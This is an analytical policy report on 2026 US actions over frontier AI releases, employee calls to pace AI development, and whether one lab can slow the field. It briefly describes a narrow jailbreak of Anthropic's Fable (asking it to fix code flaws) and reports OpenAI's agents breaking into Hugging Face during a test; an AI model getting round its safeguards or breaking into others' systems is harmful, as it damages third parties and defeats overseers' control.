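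The government's reasons are still not entirely clear. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details, but understood from officials that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) also reported a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Unofficial sources cited in defence-industry.eu's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* said that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the problem and disable the model temporarily, and that the company refused.

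All these accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. Anthropic could deal with a jailbreak by improving Fable's filters. If a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, which has fewer filters, Anthropic would need to improve its customer vetting or its security. Cutting off every foreigner makes most sense as an emergency measure while officials find out how serious the problem is.

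Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify the order. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. The technique described to Anthropic was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic (2026) later found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack on one of the flaws. These included its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If the company is right, the order did not keep this ability from China.

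The comparison does not settle whether Fable was safe, because Anthropic chose the models and ran the tests in its own defence, and tested only the technique it had been shown. Anthropic had said at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so an official could reasonably treat a narrow jailbreak as a warning. But Anthropic believed that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases. It said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

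The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using a power over emerging technologies that one export control expert said the department had never used. Other experts told Reuters that a company does not normally export a hosted model, because the model stays on the company's servers. Customers use it remotely, and export rules do not control remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) added that Commerce often sends private letters restricting sales to particular foreign buyers, but had never applied one so broadly. Anthropic complied the same day, so the order took effect before any court could consider these doubts.

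More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word", as quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). If developers conclude that such warnings invite restrictions, they may be less open about their models' dangers, which would leave officials even less well informed.

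Lutnick restored access in stages. On 26 June he allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 but reserved the right to change the terms. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them before they caused harm, according to DW, and to work with the government on release standards. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

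The less restricted model came back first because officials could approve its users one by one. Fable had stronger filters but was meant for the general public, so officials had to rely on them.

### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 went on sale, the two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to give the model only to approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

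OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that the first group had 20 partners and that Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. OpenAI accepted it this time because it thought cooperation was the surest way to a wider release within weeks.

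CAISI ran further tests, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials, whose technical abilities he called "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Officials may therefore have made the model safer, but Altman also had good reason to praise people who could delay his next product.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
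|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence requirement under export law | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Immediate effect | All customers lost access | Approved partners got access first |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days |

A White House official denied that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, saying "No such permission is required or granted." This fits the June order, which makes testing voluntary. But according to Axios' source, Lutnick had told Altman he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The government had also just ordered the best models of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, off the market. OpenAI had been cooperating with officials before that order, so fear may not explain its consent, but the order made refusal look much riskier.

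### The unpublished framework

In early August the White House announced that the framework required by the June order was complete, but declined to publish it. The order classified only the capability test and its threshold. An official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August.

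People familiar with the meeting disclosed some of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define those terms (Nolan, 2026, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. Officials can then test a realistic version, but most of the 30-day review adds to the delay because the company has little work left to do. The developer's staff would have limited access to the model during the review. This would address some of the risks of internal use, and would also stop the company from using the model for research while it waits.

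Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, even though developers can't recall them after release. The exclusion could help companies that publish weights, because they avoid a month's delay, or hurt them if customers prefer models the government has examined. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most worry US officials, although their developers would have had little reason to volunteer.

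*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The article does not name the models or its sources. If the report is right, companies had less freedom to decide on releases than the White House claimed in July.

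### Objections from opposite sides

Trump's allies disagreed about how far the government should go. While Lutnick and the White House cyber office were restricting models, David Sacks said the administration was departing from the president's strategy for winning the AI race and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril," according to Axios.

The government was also divided over which agency should judge models. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, then defended the centre's staff as "a trusted resource" for American AI companies. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 that summer, even though the June order had given the NSA's director the authority to decide which models to cover.

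The NSA has skilled staff and can handle secrets, but it also collects foreign intelligence, so it may want to use a dangerous model as well as protect the public from it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat and co-sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models so that outsiders can question its decisions. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to assess the most sensitive capabilities.

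Investors objected to unpredictable orders that could reduce the value of their holdings. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group that wants enforceable AI rules, said a rulebook did not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Critics cited in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) said that without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour some companies over others.

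Officials need some discretion because models change faster than Congress can write laws, and nobody can specify every dangerous capability in advance. But the government could keep the details of its tests secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long it may take, what evidence can justify a delay and how a company can appeal. These rules would address much of what both groups dislike without helping companies cheat on the tests.

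Only Congress can give government review of AI releases a firm legal basis, and in September neither Congress nor Trump was in a hurry to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). In December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei again suggested that the government should be able to block both the training and the release of models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

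### European rules, state laws and lawsuits

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. They must document how a model works and publish a summary of its training data. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test for serious dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Unlike the US framework, these duties also cover open-weight models. Companies do not need approval before releasing a model, but the European Commission can order them to restrict or withdraw it.

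California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules. New York legislators had passed an earlier version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban.

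| Law | Can officials order a model's withdrawal? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York | No | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

For a company earning $100 million a month from a new model, a $1 million fine equals about seven hours of revenue, so the fine would give the company little financial reason to delay a release. The EU's maximum fine would be about $1 billion for a company with annual revenue of $33 billion. The state laws can still affect companies in other ways, because employees, journalists and courts can compare a company's conduct with its published framework.

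States can also sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

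California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). The attack began in a company test, so a win for California could make developers more careful with models they have not yet released. Lawsuits come after the harm and may take years, but they do not require the state to predict which models will be dangerous, and they let its lawyers demand internal documents that a regulator might never see.

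### Withholding discoveries instead of models

On 3 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, private messages and state secrets. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

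The companies had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. A company can decide whether to publish a model's discoveries separately from whether to release the model. Publishing a discovery, like publishing a model's weights, is irreversible. Even a vague announcement could help an attacker by showing that there is a weakness to find.

But the public needed some warning, because replacing cryptography takes years and spies can store encrypted messages now to read once they have a method. On 2 December federal agencies urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Their warnings were hard to reconcile. The NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a joint notice from three agencies found no immediate and widespread danger, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and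 OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the discoveries but announced no pause. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

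The companies and the NSA therefore seem to agree that the details should stay secret, but they differ over whether to keep looking for weaknesses. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, in which case the research might give an adversary the method. The argument for continuing is stronger if the companies can protect their findings and if other researchers are already close to the same discoveries.

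The NSA has mixed interests because it protects American communications and also reads foreign ones. A secret weakness helps it read foreign communications until other countries fix it. The agency's public call for everyone to change their cryptography suggests that it put protection first in this case.

VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

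## What it costs to propose slowing down

A company or employee that proposes a slowdown may lose standing with investors, colleagues, officials or the public, even if nobody slows down. This loss is separate from any loss caused by the delay itself. An engineer may lose standing for a proposal that everyone ignores and that delays no model. A company that joins a slowdown somebody else proposed loses revenue but may not lose standing.

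### Four kinds of damage

Investors and recruits may conclude that a company that wants to slow down is weak, and a researcher who wants to work on the best models may then choose a rival. Their suspicion has some basis, since a company that is falling behind has much to gain from a rule that stops everybody.

Colleagues may see a proposal to slow down as disloyal because their shares and work depend on the next model. Others may see it as disloyal to the country. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's negative view of AI and feared that this view would endanger American leadership.

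Someone who proposes slowing down may also look alarmist. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained in July 2026 that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. This charge is hard to refute because, if a slowdown prevents a disaster, the public sees the same outcome as if the warning had been false.

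People who propose a slowdown may look self-serving, because it could protect the companies already in the lead. A company can respond by showing that a slowdown would hurt it, but its investors will dislike hearing that. When people make the proposal as a group, each of them looks less disloyal and less alarmist, but a joint statement by the leading companies can look more like a plan to divide the market and may raise antitrust questions.

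### How agreement can stay hidden

A manager can sideline one engineer who calls for a slowdown, but not half the department. Each person therefore risks less as more people speak up, so many may wait for others to begin.

Suppose there are two groups of ten employees, all of whom privately favour slower development. Each person has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak up before they will. In group A the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. Group B is identical except that one person's threshold is 2 instead of 1. The first person speaks but nobody follows, so only one of the ten appears to favour slower development.

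| Situation | Thresholds | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Group B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Group B, after a milder demand lowers each threshold above 0 by one | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| Group B, if an organiser collects names privately and publishes them only if all ten sign | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this reasoning in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while a nearly identical one does not. A sudden wave of signatures may therefore follow a very small change in opinion, or none. New evidence that made everyone in group B slightly bolder would have the same effect as the milder demand.

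Silence is still weak evidence of hidden agreement. An observer would also see only one person speak if nine members of group B wanted faster development. People may also stay silent for legal reasons. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Such an agreement can stop even someone with a threshold of zero, who would otherwise speak without waiting for others.

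### The pause letter of 2023

Eight days after GPT-4 came out, on 22 March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute urged laboratories to spend six months without training anything more powerful than that model. The letter gained more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but few came from staff at the leading laboratories.

In *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the contributors. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". But all the respondents thought AI companies were moving too fast, and they wanted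 developers, regulators and the public to take notice.

Some signatories outside the companies also hoped that by speaking first they would make caution easier for people inside. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Benjamin Kuipers, another signatory, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies did not trust one another to observe it.

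These interviews cannot explain why laboratory staff did not sign, because Struckman and Kupiec spoke only to people who had. They do show that a list of signatures can overstate agreement as well as hide it. Anyone who counted the signatures as votes for a six-month pause would have included many people who did not expect one and some who did not want one.

A second statement reveals more about the laboratories, and it suggests that their leaders found it easier to warn of AI's dangers than to agree to halt. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, although TIME noted that nobody from Meta had. Little new evidence about AI had appeared in the two months since the pause letter. The new statement named a worse danger than most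 of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees feared, but it did not require any company to stop work.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement Pacing the Frontier (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. The signatories warned that this research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that "intense competitive pressure" discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

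The AI workers did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet, name a date or level of capability at which a slowdown should begin, or promise anything on their employers' behalf. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that "they don't want a pause". Their careful wording only partly protected them from being reported as asking for more. ABC11 (2026) headlined its story *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

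The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day has 1,134 entries (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later there were more than 1,300, according to a statement by Gottheimer, a congressman who backed the request (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition*, 2026).

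Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening.

| Employer | Signatories in the first-day copy | Estimated share of staff | Attitude at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Chief executive signed and company endorsed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Company endorsed the letter |
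| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% | Some senior executives signed |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Chief scientist signed; chief executive criticised talk of doom |

For many of these people, signing took little courage. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders. Staff signed at the highest rate where leaders were most supportive, which suggests that an employer's attitude affects how risky it is to speak. But people who worry about AI may also be more likely to join Anthropic.

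Even so, 267 people, almost a quarter of those who signed on the first day, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but others probably still expected signing to hurt them. About 96% of staff at the three largest groups had not signed. Nobody knows how many of them disagreed, were afraid or had never seen the letter.

### What had changed since 2023

The evidence had changed a great deal since 2023, when laboratory staff could only imagine AI doing their jobs. By 2026 they could watch it happen. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first main stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that models were doing more of the work every month. The company had disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and at least one signatory cited the break-in. But a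 week is little time to organise staff at several rival companies, so the incident probably added names to an effort already under way.

The demand was also much milder. Mowshowitz points to three choices that widened its appeal: the drafters asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" instead of "pause", and left out the full extent of the dangers. Comments collected by akrolsmir show how much disagreement this wording could accommodate. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon.

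Because of such breadth, readers cannot tell from the list how many signatories would support a real slowdown. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, accused the drafters of "softpedaling". Outsiders continue to sign much stronger demands. In 2025, more than 50,000 people backed a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

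People probably also found it easier to sign because others were signing. Organisers circulated the July letter before publishing it, so nobody had to support it publicly alone. Some signatories saw this as the letter's purpose. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning something that everyone knows and knows that the others know. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once staff in different laboratories, and in China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down.

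Employees had already spoken out together that year. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged their companies to resist military pressure for fewer limits on AI. Staff at Amazon and Microsoft joined a similar campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). These letters asked employers to turn down particular business, far more than the July letter did, so a demand does not always have to be mild for employees to sign on.

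The contrast between the two 2023 statements is the clearest evidence that the size of the demand matters, because little else changed between them. In 2026 all three explanations predict the same outcome, so the list of names cannot distinguish between them. An anonymous survey of laboratory staff before and after the letter could have shown whether they had changed their minds or only become more willing to speak.

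### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the regulated firms. He says Anthropic spreads fear so that the government will adopt rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Sacks calls the result "a DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicts long queues of models waiting for approval.

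Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic can pay for independent testing and complicated paperwork but a ten-person start-up cannot. He adds that limits on open models would push customers towards closed ones such as Anthropic's.

Costs of this kind do favour large firms. A rule that cost every developer $10 million would take 0.03% of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, but half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million a year. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

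An exemption would cut the start-up's bill to zero, so it answers Miller's example well. It does less for a challenger large enough to fall under the rules but much smaller than Anthropic. It does not help a developer of open models near the frontier, whose weights might never pass a test designed for models that a company can withdraw.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, makes almost the opposite accusation. He told followers that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the reverse. His example was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Axios reports that OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. That work does not explain why OpenAI would oppose the audits.

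Sacks thinks the companies want regulation too much, while Bores thinks they want it too little. Both could be right if a company supports rules that burden its rivals and opposes rules that burden itself. The most useful evidence would therefore be a record of which rules each company has backed or opposed and whom those rules would have burdened. A sincere company should accept some rules that burden it more than they burden its competitors. It should also hold the same position whether it is leading or behind, and ask for the same things in private meetings as in public. Researchers could test this using lobbying disclosures and internal emails.

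A company can sincerely want a joint slowdown without being willing to stop alone, just as a government can sincerely want a disarmament treaty without disarming alone. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, suggested a simpler test when he wrote of the July signatories' companies that "They could just stop," but smaller sacrifices are more informative. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms show that both companies will give up something, although the contract Anthropic lost was small and OpenAI has not said how much it gave up by pausing.

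A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, so it helps to ask whether people without the same interest support it. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI urged the laboratories to agree on a common pace until safety work had overtaken the race for capability. Politicians have their own interests, but shutting out Anthropic's competitors is not obviously one of them.

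### Employees who spoke alone

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, six weeks after signing the July letter. He did not want to contribute to Anthropic's race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Giving up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups makes a warning harder to dismiss as self-serving, but it ends whatever influence the person had inside the company.

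Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was doing its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

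Hubinger and Pachocki had also signed in July, and all three went much further on their own than the letter had. We would expect this from the threshold example if the letter made later statements safer. But they may also have been responding to new evidence, since OpenAI had just released Astra and was about to announce its solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Senior researchers also have less to fear than most, so their openness is a poor guide to what a junior engineer could risk. Their employers would struggle to replace them, and critics cannot easily say that they do not understand the technology.

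### Voters and peers

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). YouGov and the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) give similar totals.

| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
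|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

In August 2023, 72% of voters already preferred to slow AI development, according to a survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute cited in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). Laboratory staff therefore had little reason to fear voters when they declined to sign the pause letter that March, and a swing in public opinion cannot explain why more than a thousand signed in 2026.

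Voters are less supportive of a slowdown when it might mean losing to another country. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. Among the public as a whole, though, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China. A politician could lose votes by proposing that America slow down alone, but probably not by proposing that America and China slow down together.

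Someone who proposes a slowdown may also gain little from public support. People who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still vote on prices or immigration, and 39% of the adults in Labow's poll trust neither party to handle AI well. The backlash therefore seems to come mainly from investors, colleagues, rival executives and officials, and public support may even make them angrier. Baker complained that warnings had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that the public distrusted AI companies because they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

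### The cost of looking reckless

Companies can also lose standing by hurrying. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and that people became less likely to trust businesses to use it responsibly. In a 2025 survey covered by The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 77% of respondents wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. A company that looks reckless may also lose employees like Coxon.

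Much of this distrust is directed at the whole industry, but whoever proposes a slowdown is criticized individually. A single company therefore has more to fear from looking timid than from hurrying, unless the public can trace an accident to it, as it could with the Hugging Face break-in. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards he told a podcast audience that the world might need to pace AI development.

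## Whether one party alone can slow the field

Many people who want AI development to slow down also believe that no company can slow it alone. In the summer of 2026, Axios described this as a growing consensus among people who build frontier models. Some campaigners agree. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause".

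The argument has four premises:

1. If one party holds back, the others continue.
2. They soon reach the same capability.
3. The party that held back loses money, staff and influence.
4. Nobody controls the others.

Losing money, staff and influence can affect whether the field slows only indirectly, by leading a company to stop holding back or deterring it from starting.

Pausing development can delay when anyone first reaches a capability, but withholding a finished model can delay only the capability's spread to other people.

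### How far one pause can move the frontier

Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival works at the same speed whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses for two weeks, the next advance comes two weeks late, because nobody else is close enough to make it sooner. If the leader pauses for a year, the rival catches up after four months and makes the advance itself, so it comes only four months late.

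A single company can slow the field by pausing, but only if it is ahead. The pause delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. A company in second place can therefore pause for as long as it likes without delaying the frontier.

The leads American AI companies hold over one another are often very short. On 23 October 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on Epoch AI's index of general capability, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If either company had paused that day, the other could have continued on schedule. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was five points ahead.

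### GPT-2 and the first Claude

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but, fearing misuse of the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, released only a version with 124 million. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million on 20 August (OpenAI, *GPT-2*, 2019). That same month, researchers at Brown University, including the graduate students Gokaslan and Cohen, published their own replication of the full model. In *OpenGPT-2*, they argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

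OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November. It acknowledged that other groups had already released larger language models, but it wanted to complete its staged release as a test case for future developers. The policy had kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. OpenAI had also made GPT-2 easier to copy by publishing a paper on how it built the model.

Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022. According to NDTV, Dario Amodei has said the company held it back because releasing it might have pushed others to launch models without proper safety checks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

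Anthropic may have added to the pressure without releasing anything. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, a company that wants to avoid starting a race may have to keep its work secret as well as unreleased.

### How soon rivals matched Mythos Preview

The evidence about Mythos Preview is better, because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it and its rivals the same tests. Mythos was the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

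When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, observers thought OpenAI was about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*. Twenty-three days later, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed an attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

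OpenAI was slightly further behind than these results suggest, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos. A newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, which mostly measure how well models turn known flaws into attacks. It puts the version that Anthropic's partners received about seven months ahead of the previous trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The gap is roughly four months of progress at the previous rate, but the estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 3 to 13 months for Mythos and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5.

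By 23 June, OpenAI had improved its specialist model GPT-5.5-Cyber enough to beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). An American rival had therefore caught up within 11 weeks, at least by some measures.

Claims that Chinese AI had matched American models also came early. The security company 360 said its AI had found about 1,000 previously unknown flaws (OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*). In June, researchers found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched the latest American models at finding bugs but not at some other tasks (OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*).

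Finding bugs is a poor test of whether a rival has caught up, because older models were already good at it. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Its clearest advantage was in building attacks. On tests that included this skill, GLM-5.2 performed like American models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

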